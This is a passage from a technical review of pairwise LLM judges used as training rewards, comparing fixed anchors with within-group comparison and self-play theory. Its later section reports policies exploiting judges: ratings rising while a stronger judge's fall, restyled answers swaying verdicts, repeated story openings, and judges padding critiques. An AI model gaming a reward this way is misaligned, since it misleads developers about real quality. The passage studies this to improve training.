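A leaderboard averages hundreds of verdicts to rank models, whereas a training reward usually uses only one or a few verdicts about a single prompt. Cycles that disappear from a leaderboard can therefore still affect individual training updates. If 2.86% of triples are cyclic, a group of eight responses has an average of 1.6 cyclic triples out of 56, and a group of 16 has an average of 16 out of 560. The number of prompts a leaderboard needs doesn't carry over to training in the same way, because training doesn't have to settle each comparison and random errors partly cancel over many updates.

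Responses from one policy are also much more alike than answers from 22 models. To measure the difference, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, collected two sets of answers to each of 650 questions. One set had six answers from six models of varying ability, and the other had six from a single model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Judges compared every pair within a set in both orders, giving 30 verdicts per set. Feng and colleagues then counted the fewest verdicts that would have to change for the set to fit a ranking, with ties allowed.

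| Judge | Pairs inconsistent across orders, six models | Pairs inconsistent across orders, one model | Changes needed, one model | Minimum due to inconsistent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% | 4.08 | 3.75 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% | 6.70 | 6.54 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 16.0% | 46.0% | 7.76 | 6.90 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% | 8.87 | 8.60 |

Both kinds of inconsistency roughly tripled when all the answers came from one model. Feng and colleagues present the number of changes as a measure of global logic, but most of the changes come from the first kind of inconsistency, because each pair with inconsistent verdicts requires at least one change, as the last column shows. Contradictions between different pairs account for less than one change per set, although some inconsistent pairs may hide further cycles. Order-dependent verdicts are therefore much more common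 than stable cycles for responses from a single policy.

Having the judge write one rubric per question and use it for every pair reduced inconsistency across orders by 16% and the number of changes by 11%. OpenRS writes new criteria for each pair, so the standard can shift more between comparisons.

A fixed anchor is also harder to choose in training because the responses are so similar. Suppose the qualities of the models on a leaderboard follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the judge always picks the better text. An anchor 1 unit above the average separates about 27% of pairs. If the responses in a training group have a standard deviation of 0.3, the same anchor separates only about 0.1%. The upside-down U is much narrower in training, so an anchor that would be slightly too strong for a leaderboard could be useless as a training opponent. Probabilities or graded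 verdicts reduce this effect, as they did for o3.

A developer can check an anchor with little computation before training. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used ten prompts and at least three models to estimate how informative each anchor would be, and their estimates had a correlation of at least 0.86 with the full benchmark results. The equivalent in training would be to sample a few responses to some of the prompts and measure how often they get different verdicts when compared with each candidate anchor.

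Such a check goes out of date as the policy improves. Don-Yehiya and colleagues note that the best anchor depends on the models being compared and must get stronger as they do. The opponents in Writing-RL's ladder and in pivot schemes are meant to get stronger in this way.

Within-group comparison has a different problem when preferences are truly cyclic. Suppose the policy mostly writes texts like A from the example above. Texts like C then win most of their comparisons, so training makes them more common. Once they dominate, texts like B start to win, followed by texts like A. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that training on a policy's own samples can oscillate in this way for some cyclic preferences. In its simulations, oscillation was common with cyclic preferences derived from human feedback, and grew stronger when the policy's own samples had more influence on later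 training. A fixed anchor avoids this because a text's expected reward doesn't depend on what else the policy is writing. Most observed cycles look like random errors, though, so there is little reason to expect strong oscillation in an ordinary training run.

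## RRC and a test of fixed anchors beside mutual comparison

*RRC* trains one policy against fixed texts and an otherwise identical policy on comparisons within its own groups, using the same judges and training algorithm for both. None of the experiments so far made this comparison. *RRC* also argues that fixed opponents make training more stable, but research on self-play, in which a learner trains against itself, gives some reason to doubt this.

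### Two rewards from one judge

The judge reads two responses, reasons about them and names the better one. The researchers trained it from a Llama model of 3 or 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 human preferences with written explanations.

The baseline rewards each response with the probability that the judge prefers it to a pivot, which the policy writes in the same way as in Rubric-ARM. The problem is that a judge's verdict is nearly certain once it has written out its reasoning, so the probability is close to 0 or 1. In a related judge that grades one response at a time, 88% of the probabilities were within 0.1 of 0 or 1.

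*RRC* instead rewards each response with $\alpha$ times its number of wins. Self-competitive ranking compares the $m$ responses in a group with one another in a round-robin. Anchor-guided ranking compares each response with $n$ anchors, which a fixed reference policy writes for each prompt before training starts. The main runs used $m = n = 8$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, so rewards ranged from 0 to 0.7 in self-competitive ranking and from 0 to 0.8 in anchor-guided ranking.

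Several anchors give a much finer reward than one. Suppose the judge is consistent and the anchors are about as good as the responses, as they should be early in training. Two responses then get the same reward only if no anchor falls between them in quality. If the $n$ anchors and two responses are in random order of quality, this happens with probability $2/(n+2)$, which is 67% with one anchor and 20% with eight. In a group of eight responses, one anchor therefore separates 9 of the 28 pairs on average, and eight anchors separate 22. Rewards also saturate later with more anchors. If each response beats each anchor 95% of the time, independently, all eight rewards are equal in 66% of groups with one anchor and 4% with eight.

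Anchors can also reflect how large a quality gap is. Suppose four responses have qualities 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 3. A consistent judge gives them 0, 1, 2 and 3 wins in a round-robin, as if they were evenly spaced. Against anchors of quality 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, they get 0, 0, 0 and 4 wins, so only the last response gets a positive advantage.

The judge sees each pair in random order, which adds a lot of noise when there is only one anchor. With eight anchors and a position bias of 0.5 in log-odds, the order typically shifts a response's win rate by only about 4 points. Always putting the anchors in the same position would remove this noise.

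### Repairing a cycle by hand

Both schemes have a version in which the judge reads each pair eight times and the majority decides. In the round-robin, this version also removes cycles with the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest votes. Finding that ranking is NP-hard, so the work can grow very quickly with the number of texts. Davenport and Kalagnanam (2004), in *A Computational Study of the Kemeny Rule for Preference Aggregation*, developed a faster approximate method, and *RRC* uses it as follows:

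1. Take the undecided pair with the largest margin of votes.
2. Rank the winner above the loser.
3. Add whatever follows from the decisions so far. If A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C.
4. Repeat until every pair has an order.

Suppose the votes on three responses form a cycle:

| Pair | Votes | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 7–1 | 6 | A goes above B |
| B against C | 6–2 | 4 | B goes above C, so A goes above C |
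| C against A | 5–3 | 2 | Ignored, because A is already above C |

The order A, B, C contradicts 1 + 2 + 5 = 8 of the 24 votes. The next best order, C, A, B, contradicts 10, so the approximate method has found the Kemeny ranking. Before the repair, each response had one win and an advantage of zero. Afterwards, A, B and C have 2, 1 and 0 wins and advantages of +1.22, 0 and −1.22. A group that gave no training signal now produces a full-sized update, on the assumption that the 5–3 verdict was mistaken.

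With a single vote per pair, every margin would be the same and the result would depend on how the software breaks ties. Even with eight votes, two equally good responses would split 4–4 about 27% of the time, and the algorithm then favours the one with the lower number. The approximation is hardly necessary, because a group of eight has only 40,320 possible orders and a computer can check them all in far less time than the judge needs to read the texts.

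Removing the repair lowered the score on AlpacaEval2, an instruction-following test, by 0.6 points with the smaller judge and 1.9 with the larger one. If nothing else changed in those runs, the score with the larger judge would have been 38.1 with voting but no repair, compared with 38.7 with neither. Voting shouldn't make the reward worse, so differences of about a point between runs are probably due to chance.

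### The cost of each scheme

A round-robin among $m$ responses takes $m(m-1)/2$ comparisons, which grows quadratically. *RRC* gives this formula and describes the growth as quadratic, but also wrongly equates it with $m \log m$. *IRPM*, a paper on training judges to score single responses, notes that 100 responses need nearly 5,000 comparisons, whereas $m \log_2 m$ would be 664.

Anchor-guided ranking takes $m \times n$ comparisons, and *RRC* presents it as the cheaper scheme. That is true only when $n$ is less than $(m-1)/2$, or at most three anchors for a group of eight. With the eight anchors of the main runs, it is cheaper only for groups of 18 or more. The table covers the runs with the larger judge, in which a Llama policy of 8 billion parameters reasons before it answers:

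| Reward | Judge calls per group | Training time | AlpacaEval2 | Arena-Hard v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability against a pivot | 8 | 10.5 h | 35.8 | 7.8 |
| Round-robin | 28 | 13.2 h | 38.7 | 9.0 |
| Eight anchors | 64 | 10.6 h | 39.4 | 11.0 |
| Round-robin, eight votes and repair | 224 | 15.2 h | 40.0 | 10.4 |
| Eight anchors, eight votes | 512 | 11.8 h | 41.3 | 11.2 |

The anchor runs were faster despite making more than twice as many judge calls. This may be because the judge can compare a response with the anchors as soon as that response is finished, while a round-robin comparison has to wait for both responses. Generating the anchors took about an hour on 16 GPUs.

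Each response faces seven opponents in the round-robin and eight in the anchor scheme. The main runs are therefore better matched than the call counts suggest, because every round-robin comparison counts for two responses.

### How the two schemes scored

The headline gains, both from anchor-guided ranking with eight votes, are from 35.8% to 41.3% on AlpacaEval2 and from 8.0% to 11.2% on Arena-Hard v2. The 8.0% comes from a variant of the baseline in which the judge answers without reasoning first; the ordinary baseline scored 7.8%. AlpacaEval2 has 805 prompts and Arena-Hard v2 has 500, so the gains are about 2.3 and 1.7 times their standard errors, not counting variation between training runs.

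The best run made 64 times as many judge calls as the baseline, so the researchers also tested the baseline with a comparable number of calls. With the smaller judge, repeated votes against the same pivot raised the baseline's AlpacaEval2 score from 31.4 to 32.8, while averaging the probabilities instead lowered it to 30.1. Without voting, the round-robin scored 36.4 and the anchors 35.8. Comparing each response with several others therefore helped more than repeating the comparison with one, whether the others came from the group or the reference policy.

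The direct comparison uses twelve pairs of runs that differ only in the scheme. Eight pairs use the Llama policy and four use a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy. The table shows the anchors' average lead in points.

| Test | Llama, 8 pairs | Qwen, 4 pairs | Pairs in which anchors lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval2 | +0.31 | −0.60 | 6, with 1 tie |
| Arena-Hard v2 | +0.88 | +0.65 | 12 |
| WildBench (requests from real users) | +1.34 | +0.90 | 10 |
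| MMLU-Redux (knowledge) | +0.31 | +3.38 | 9 |
| MATH-500 | +1.35 | +3.05 | 12 |

Luck alone is unlikely to explain a lead in all twelve pairs on two different tests. But the lead is small on the chat tests, which are the closest to open-ended writing, and it averages zero on AlpacaEval2. The largest gains are in Qwen's knowledge and mathematics scores, where the correct answer doesn't depend on a judge's taste.

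The researchers also varied the number of anchors. Eight or sixteen gave most of the benefit, and with 256 the scores levelled off or fell slightly. The researchers suggest that so many anchors become repetitive, but repetition alone shouldn't make the reward worse.

The scaling factor $\alpha$ may be the cause. Policies that reason before answering also receive a reward of 1 for using the required format. GRPO cancels any factor common to all rewards, so $\alpha$ matters only relative to this bonus. In the round-robin, scores held steady for $\alpha$ between 0.05 and 0.5 and declined above 1. If $\alpha$ stayed at 0.1 with 256 anchors, the reward for wins could reach 25.6 and far exceed the format bonus.

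Every anchor came from the reference policy. The researchers defend that choice only in theory and didn't test whether the source matters by running with eight anchors sampled from the current policy. They also report no training curves. They saved a checkpoint every 100 steps and kept the one that did best on 500 validation prompts, so a collapse late in training wouldn't show in the final scores. The experiments therefore can't show whether fixed anchors make training more stable.

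### A fixed objective and a moving one

The theoretical argument starts from what training maximises. Let $V(\pi, \mu)$ be the chance that a response from policy $\pi$ beats one from policy $\mu$:

$$V(\pi, \mu) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \mu}\,[\,p(y, y')\,].$$

The objective with anchors from a fixed reference policy $\mu$ is $V(\pi, \mu)$, which stays the same function of $\pi$ throughout training. If the opponents instead come from the current policy, they get stronger as it improves, so the same text can receive a lower reward later in training. *RRC* concludes that this changing objective should make policy updates noisier and training less stable.

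Within-group comparison doesn't have a fixed objective that could rise. Suppose the judge has no position bias, so $p(y, y') + p(y', y) = 1$. Both texts come from the same policy, so exchanging their names changes nothing on average:

$$V(\pi, \pi) = \mathbb{E}[p(y, y')] = \mathbb{E}[p(y', y)] = 1 - V(\pi, \pi).$$

Hence $V(\pi, \pi) = 1/2$ for every policy, good or bad.

The policy can still improve while its average win rate stays at one half. Suppose it writes only two texts, and the good one beats the bad one 90% of the time. If it writes the good text with probability $s$, the good text's win rate is $0.5s + 0.9(1-s)$ and the bad text's is $0.1s + 0.5(1-s)$. The difference is 0.4 for any $s$, so training keeps making the good text more common.

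This works because the update ignores part of the gradient. In *RRC*'s derivation, the gradient has one term for the policy's responses and another for the effect of its changes on its opponents. For a policy playing itself, the two terms cancel exactly, because $V(\pi, \pi)$ is constant. GRPO treats the rewards as given numbers and never computes the second term. It follows

$$\nabla_\theta V(\pi_\theta, \mu)\,\big|_{\mu = \pi_\theta},$$

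which is the direction that would improve the policy if its opponents stood still, and then samples new opponents. The drift therefore doesn't enter any single update. It changes the function that the next update will climb.

Whether that does any harm depends on the judge's preferences. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) studied this question for game-playing agents in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*. If one rating per agent explains every result, training against any fixed opponent has the same optimum, but the gradient fades once the learner is much stronger than that opponent. Self-play avoids this by supplying stronger opponents. But in cyclic games such as rock-paper-scissors, a learner can keep beating its latest version while getting worse against earlier ones. They prove that any symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a part that ratings explain and a purely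 cyclic part.

### The minimax winner

If preferences form cycles, no single text is best, so self-play theory aims for something else. A minimax winner is a policy that wins at least half the time against every other policy:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\mu} V(\pi, \mu).$$

This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that if two players both use $\pi^*$, neither could gain by switching. A minimax winner always exists, though it may have to write several texts. If one text beats all the others, the minimax winner always writes that text.

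The repaired cycle makes a good example. Suppose the votes reflect true probabilities, so A beats B 87.5% of the time, B beats C 75% and C beats A 62.5%. The minimax winner then writes A with probability 1/3, B with probability 1/6 and C with probability 1/2. Against A, for instance, it wins

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(0.5) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0.125) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.625) = 0.5.$$

It also wins as often as it loses against B and C. The Kemeny repair ranks C last and discourages it, while the minimax winner produces C more often than any other response. The repair is right if C's win over A was a mistake, but if readers really do prefer C to A, the repair suppresses a text they want.

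If B is a fixed anchor, the best reply is to write only A, which beats B 87.5% of the time but loses to C 62.5% of the time. More anchors don't necessarily help. Against a reference policy that writes the three texts equally often, A wins 58% of comparisons, while B and C each win 46%, so the best reply is still to write only A. The minimax winner would score only 50% against any of these anchors, so a developer who watched that win rate would think it a worse policy than writing only A.

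The main theoretical result for within-group comparison is in Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Each response's reward is its expected win rate $w_t(y)$ against the current policy, and the exact form of the update is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)\, e^{\eta\, w_t(y)}.$$

This rule is a no-regret algorithm, which means that over time it does almost as well as the best fixed choice in hindsight. If $R(T)$ is the total shortfall after $T$ steps, the average of all the policies so far is within $2R(T)/T$ of a minimax winner, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. That distance usually shrinks towards zero in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, but when one policy is clearly best it shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/T$, so allowing for cycles does little to slow convergence when there are none.

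*REBEL* (2024) describes applying the method to language models by sampling at least two responses, comparing each pair and using the win rate as the reward. Round-robin rewards with GRPO are close to this, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which changes the step size for each prompt. Rewards that depend only on ranks, such as ArenaRL's or the repaired wins in *RRC*, fit the theorem less closely because they aren't win rates.

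The guarantee applies to the average of all the policies in a training run, but developers normally release one of the last. Swamy and colleagues showed the difference by rewarding a simulated four-legged robot for its final position, with preferences that ran in a cycle around a circle. The minimax winner spreads its positions evenly around the circle. The trained robot's preferred position kept moving around the circle, so its positions were evenly spread only over the whole course of training. In a simpler test with three options and cyclic preferences, the method found the minimax winner almost exactly. The remaining tests were control tasks. When the researchers reversed some verdicts at random, the win-rate method did noticeably worse on some of these tasks than a learned reward model, which averages out errors.

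### Guarantees for the final policy

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, proved a result about the final policy by changing the opponent. Their method, Nash-MD, uses a blend of the current policy and the starting policy $\mu$:

$$\log \pi'(y) = (1-\beta)\log \pi(y) + \beta \log \mu(y) + c,$$

where $c$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. With $\beta = 0$ this is self-play, and with $\beta = 1$ the opponent is always the starting policy. They also add a penalty of strength $\tau$ for drifting away from $\mu$. In the theoretical version, $\beta$ shrinks during training, and after $T$ steps the policy's divergence from the equilibrium of the penalised game is at most $8/(\tau^2(T+1))$.

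That guarantee is weak in practice. With the paper's experimental settings of $\tau = 0.008$ and 10,000 steps, the bound is 12.5, where 0 would mean identical policies. The proof also assumes that each response's probability can change separately, which isn't true of a neural network.

Ordinary self-play with a drift penalty also has guarantees of this kind. Munos and colleagues cite a 2024 method, MTPO, whose final policy provably converges, but at a speed that depends on the smallest probability the starting policy gives to any response, which is tiny for long texts. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) gives a general way to turn results about the average policy into results about the last one. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, prove that a modified self-play rule converges fast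 without a penalty, provided some equilibrium gives every response a positive probability. That condition holds for the three-text cycle but not for a set with one clearly best text. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) notes that no general guarantee is known for games with more than two players.

Training can still converge with a moving target if the algorithm suits it. *RRC* is right that the usual theory of maximizing a fixed function doesn't apply, but game theory provides part of the missing theory.

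### Fixed opponents and self-play on summaries

Munos and colleagues also trained models to summarise Reddit posts with different values of $\beta$. The opponent wrote a new summary for each comparison, so at $\beta = 1$ the opponent was a fixed policy rather than a fixed text. A much larger model, PaLM 2 Large, then compared the trained policies on 2,000 pairs of summaries per matchup, with a margin of error of about 2.3 points.

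| Weight on the starting policy, $\beta$ | Wins against the starting policy | Wins against the self-play policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 98.3% | 50.0% |
| 0.125 | 98.2% | 59.2% |
| 0.25 | 98.9% | 50.4% |
| 0.375 | 98.7% | 54.5% |
| 0.5 | 98.5% | 49.9% |
| 0.625 | 98.2% | 45.1% |
| 0.75 | 96.5% | 31.0% |
| 1 (fixed opponent) | 94.3% | 21.1% |

The policy trained against a fixed opponent beat that opponent 94.3% of the time but won only 21.1% of its comparisons with the self-play policy. Munos and colleagues suggest that the first policy exploited quirks of the preference model in comparisons with the starting policy.

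The policy trained against a fixed opponent seems to have lost because it optimised its own objective poorly, so its loss isn't evidence of cyclic preferences. By definition, the best reply to the starting policy does at least as well against it as any other policy under the training judge. But under that judge, with the drift penalty included, the fixed-opponent policy scored 93.3% and the self-play policy scored 98.1%, so the fixed-opponent run never reached the best reply.

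Saturation is one likely reason, and the baseline that the algorithm subtracts from each reward may be another. Munos and colleagues always subtract one half, which is the average reward in self-play but far too low for a policy that wins 94% of the time. Nearly every response, good or bad, then gets a positive signal, which makes the updates noisier. GRPO avoids this by subtracting the group's mean, so a fixed opponent should do less badly with GRPO than it did here.

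All the preference-based runs also used the same training settings, without tuning for each opponent. The policies with $\beta$ = 0.125, 0.25 and 0.375, each trained once, won 59%, 50% and 55% of their comparisons with the self-play policy, so the advantage of a small $\beta$ over self-play is less certain than the failure at $\beta = 1$. A similar compromise would be easy to try with GRPO by comparing each response with a few fixed anchors and a few members of its own group. Neither *RRC* nor Munos and colleagues tested that combination.

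## What policies learn to exploit in a pairwise judge

The policy can learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses, such as a bias toward confident phrasing, whether its responses are compared with a fixed reference or with each other. The reward can keep rising after the writing has stopped improving, so detecting reward hacking requires a second measure of quality.

### When a small judge and a larger one disagree

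Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained story-writing policies with small judges and checked the results with a larger one. The larger judge, Gold, is a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They trained it on 21,000 pairs of stories from Reddit, counting the story with more votes as the better one, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of 1,000 other pairs. Gold then labelled about 21,800 pairs of human-written stories, which they used to train the smaller judges, of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Some answer immediately, and others reason first.

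The policies had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and trained for about 460 steps. At each step, the policy wrote two stories for each of 192 prompts, and the small judge compared each pair in both orders, which makes this within-group comparison with a group of two. The training algorithm, online DPO (direct preference optimisation), makes the preferred story more likely relative to the other and penalises drift from the starting policy.

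Raychev and colleagues saved a set of stories every ten steps and later had each judge compare the sets. They converted the results into Elo ratings, a chess scale on which a 400-point lead means ten wins for every loss. Each judge's ratings have their own zero point, so we can compare whether the two judges' ratings rise or fall, but not the ratings themselves.

When the policy and the reasoning judge had 4 billion parameters each, the small judge's ratings of the policy and Gold's moved in opposite directions after step 320. By step 460, the small judge's rating had risen from 1,808 to 1,972, while Gold's had fallen from 803 to 502. These ratings imply that the small judge would prefer the later stories 72% of the time, while Gold would prefer the earlier ones 85% of the time. Single ratings are noisy, and Gold's was 577 only ten steps before the end, but that was still 226 points below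 its peak of 803.

Judges that answered immediately caused smaller declines than reasoning judges. Across eight combinations of policy and judge size, Gold's rating fell from its peak to the end of training by an average of 60 points with immediate judges and 130 with reasoning judges.

### How judge and policy size matter

The table shows the average of the five highest Gold ratings in each run. These ratings come from a separate fit, so they aren't comparable with the 803 and 502 above.

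| Policy size | Judge size | Judge answers immediately | Judge reasons first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 4B | 1,467 | 1,326 |
| 4B | 8B | 1,513 | 1,488 |
| 4B | 14B | 1,630 | 1,437 |
| 8B | 4B | 1,645 | 1,402 |

A judge larger than the policy still helped, though the largest reasoning judge did slightly worse than the 8-billion-parameter one. Across all 16 runs, doubling the judge's size was associated with a gain of 136 points for judges that answered immediately and 116 for reasoning judges. Doubling the policy's size was associated with gains of 176 and 119 points, respectively. These figures come from a small set of single runs, so they may not hold for larger models.

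Larger policies also peaked sooner when trained with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. The two smallest policies peaked near the end of training, the 4-billion-parameter policy at about step 320, and the 8-billion-parameter policy at about step 130. A more capable policy may find the judge's weaknesses faster. But policy size can't be the whole explanation, because the largest policy peaked at step 450 with a judge of the same size that answered without reasoning first.

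The reasoning judges were more accurate than the others on human-written stories at every size, yet they produced the lower-rated policy in seven of the eight combinations. Similarly, a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge produced a better policy after 250 training steps, when it was 79.2% accurate, than after 300 steps, when it was 82.3% accurate.

Part of the reversal may come from Gold, which answers immediately and may share weaknesses with the small judges that do the same. Raychev and colleagues had a different, much larger Qwen3 model compare the best stories from both kinds of training on 40 prompts for each of two judge sizes. With 4-billion-parameter judges, Gold's ratings imply that the policy trained without judge reasoning should have won about 69% of comparisons, but it won 42.5%. With 14-billion-parameter judges, it should have won about 82% but won 62.5%. The samples are small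 and the rating gaps uncertain, but the larger Qwen3 model's choices favored that policy much less than Gold's ratings did.

A stronger penalty for drift didn't protect quality either. With a judge that answered immediately, Gold's highest rating was under 400 with the strongest penalty and over 1,100 with the weakest. Those ratings cover only 260 steps, so a weak penalty might still do harm in a longer run.

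### Irrelevant features in pairs and single texts

None of these runs used a pointwise judge, so they don't show whether comparing texts makes exploitation easier. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, compared the two kinds of judging directly, without training a policy. They had a language model rewrite the losing answer in pairs from MT-Bench to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, and instructed it to leave the facts alone, including any mistakes. The table shows how often the judge then preferred the rewritten answer, averaged over the three styles.

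| Judge | Judging pairs | Scoring one text at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.8% | 9.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.8% | 8.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 38.0% | 10.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 32.3% | 8.9% |

The overall averages were about 35% and 9%, and larger judges were no more resistant. The pairwise judges read each pair in both orders, so a simple preference for the first or second text doesn't explain the difference.

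The 35% probably overstates how much irrelevant features can sway a judge. The test had no neutral rewrite, so some reversals may be noise on close pairs. Some original answers also came from weak models such as LLaMA-13B, and a rewrite by a stronger model may have improved them. In both cases, judges that are sensitive to small differences would reverse more often.

A second test avoided much of this problem because a program could check the answers. Each of 400 prompts came with three formatting rules, and the judges had to judge only whether an answer followed them. When both answers followed every rule, pairwise judges declared a tie only 2% to 7% of the time, while pointwise judges gave the two answers identical scores 85% to 93% of the time. Pairwise judges also often chose an assertive answer that broke one or two rules over a plain answer that broke none, while pointwise scores remained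 accurate.

This is good evidence for pointwise scoring when the criteria are clear, but weaker evidence for stories, where tone is part of the quality and small differences matter. Wei and colleagues argue the reverse, that comparing texts discourages tricks such as padding, but they don't test it. Writing-Zero's scalar rewards produced longer, more self-promoting responses, which is consistent with their argument. But the algorithm differed too, so it is still unclear whether policies exploit pairwise judges more.

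### When the whole group shares a flaw

Suppose all the responses in a group have the same flaw, which lowers the quality of each by $c$. If $u_i$ is the quality that response $i$ would have without it, the Bradley-Terry model gives

$$p(y_i, y_j) = \sigma\big((u_i - c) - (u_j - c)\big) = \sigma(u_i - u_j).$$

When a flaw lowers the score of every response in the group by the same amount $c$, it cancels out, so within-group comparison can't penalise it. Against a fixed anchor $a$ without the flaw, the reward is $\sigma(u_i - c - q_a)$, which falls as $c$ grows, so a developer would see the win rate drop.

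But the anchor won't necessarily correct the flaw. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so a loss that all the responses share equally disappears from the advantages here too. The policy can learn to avoid the flaw only if at least one response in the group lacks it, and then either kind of opponent works. For example, if eight responses are equal except that one lacks a flaw that lowers quality by 2, that response wins 88% of its comparisons in a round-robin and the others win 45%. Against an anchor of the same quality as the clean response, the rates are 50% and 12%. GRPO turns both sets of rewards into the same advantages, +2.65 for the clean response and −0.38 for each of the others.

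A fixed anchor is therefore more useful for detecting a shared flaw than for removing it. This follows from the formulas, but none of the experiments covered here tested it by giving a policy a known flaw and training it against both kinds of opponent.

There is evidence that habits can spread through nearly all of a policy's output. In one of Raychev and colleagues' runs, the policy and its immediate-answer judge each had 4 billion parameters. When Gold rated the policy highest, 94% of its stories began with the same line. If each new story had a 94% chance of this opening, 88% of pairs and 61% of groups of eight would consist entirely of stories that began with it.

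Neither opponent would necessarily reveal this problem. The line may be a good opening for any one story, and a judge that compares two stories at a time can't detect that hundreds of others start the same way, which requires comparing responses across prompts. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) uses a large model to look for signs of reward hacking during training and a smaller judge to check every response. The method works with a scalar reward model for stories, but a developer could add such checks to a pairwise reward. Under GRPO, though, an equal penalty on every response in a group would cancel out.

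### Habits that beat a fixed text

Against a fixed anchor, the policy can earn its reward with anything that makes the judge prefer its response to that one text. Tripathi and colleagues tested a similar situation on MT-Bench by changing the style of the losing answer while keeping the opposing answer the same. Suppose a policy wins half its comparisons with an anchor, and restyling reverses 35% of its losses without reversing any wins. Its win rate would rise to about 67% with no improvement in content. The test shows that restyling can win over the judge, but not that a policy would learn to do this during training.

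The policy isn't shown the anchor, so it can't tailor a response to it, but it can learn habits that help it beat the anchors on average. If one model wrote them all and its stories tend to end abruptly, the policy might learn to write long endings even where they don't suit the story. Using anchors from several models, as in Writing-RL's ladder, should make such habits less effective. Both points are inferences that no experiment here isolates. The closest evidence is that Munos and colleagues' fixed-opponent policy lost heavily to their self-play policy, but poor optimisation could also explain that result.

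Within-group comparison can encourage a different kind of excess. If the judge favours longer stories, the longest in the group has an advantage however long they all are, so the policy can keep gaining by writing more. With a fixed anchor, this pressure weakens once nearly every response is long enough to win. Saturation, usually a drawback of fixed anchors, would then limit the damage. This too is only an inference, though it fits the way the small judge's ratings kept rising in Raychev and colleagues' experiment.

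### Teaching judges to give better reasons

A judge with fewer weaknesses would help whether the opponent is a fixed reference or another response from the group. One obstacle to training such a judge is that it has only two possible answers, so it can choose correctly for a bad reason. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of two answers about the French Revolution. The judge correctly preferred the first for its structure, whereas a human reader rejected the second for its historical errors. By their measure, 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices and 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's came with flawed critiques.

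Their method, RM-NLHF, rewards a judge with 1 for a right choice and 0 for a wrong one, plus a bonus if the main arguments in its critique match those in a human critique. Few datasets include human critiques, so a second model learns to predict the bonus for pairs without them. This model keeps training alongside the judge. When Wang, Wang and colleagues froze it, its accuracy declined as the judge's critiques changed.

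The judge also learned to exploit its own reward. An early version of the reward measured how many of the human arguments the judge covered, and the judge learned to write far too many criticisms. When the reward also penalised irrelevant arguments, the judge eventually learned to repeat the same criticism, so the researchers added a check for repetition.

They used the judge in a double-elimination tournament to reward a 7-billion-parameter policy for 100 training steps. On Arena-Hard v2, this policy won 52.3% and lost 39.4% of comparisons with a policy whose judge had trained only on right and wrong choices. The margin ranged from about 23 points when Gemini 3 Pro judged the test to under 6 with Qwen3-Max and Kimi K2.5. The benefit for creative writing is less clear. On LitBench, a test built from pairs of Reddit stories, the bonus raised the judge's accuracy only from 65.4% to 65.8%.

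EnGRICH, the method of Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, uses human critiques in more detail. One model lists up to five points that a good critique of the two responses should make. Another marks each point as correctly covered, missing or wrong. With $m$, $u$ and $e$ points in these categories, the critique's score is

$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}.$$

A critique that covers three points correctly, misses one and gets one wrong scores 6/9, or 0.67. If the judge also chose the right response, its reward is 1 plus half this score. When the judge chooses the wrong response in all eight attempts, it revises one of them using the marked list, without being told which response people preferred. A successful revision gives the group a training signal it would otherwise lack.

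Li, Wang and colleagues then froze each judge and used it to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen policy for 100 steps. The rewards came from double-elimination tournaments among eight responses per prompt, as in one of ArenaRL's schemes. The table includes RC-GRPO, an earlier method that also rewards judges for matching human reasons. The last column shows each policy's score on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard v2.

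| How the judge trained | Judge's accuracy on LitBench | Policy's creative-writing score |
|---|---|---|
| No policy training | – | 15.24 |
| RC-GRPO | 65.81% | 18.87 |
| Right and wrong choices only | 66.67% | 19.19 |
| RM-NLHF | 67.20% | 19.74 |
| EnGRICH | 69.58% | 21.43 |

More accurate judges produced better policies here, unlike in Raychev and colleagues' experiment. All four judges write a critique before choosing, and the training runs were short, so accuracy and usefulness had less opportunity to diverge. The ordinary judge provided 3.95 of the 6.19 points gained with EnGRICH. The remaining 2.24 points could be chance, because this part of the benchmark has only 250 prompts and each score has a standard error of about 2.5 points.

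Other work tests judges by the texts they select, which takes much less compute than training a policy. In *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026), judges picked the best of eight pieces of creative writing in a tournament. The texts picked by a judge trained on written feedback had a win rate 7.6 points higher than those picked by a judge trained with a variant of GRPO. But selection is a weaker test of a judge than training, because the policy can't adapt to the judge's preferences.

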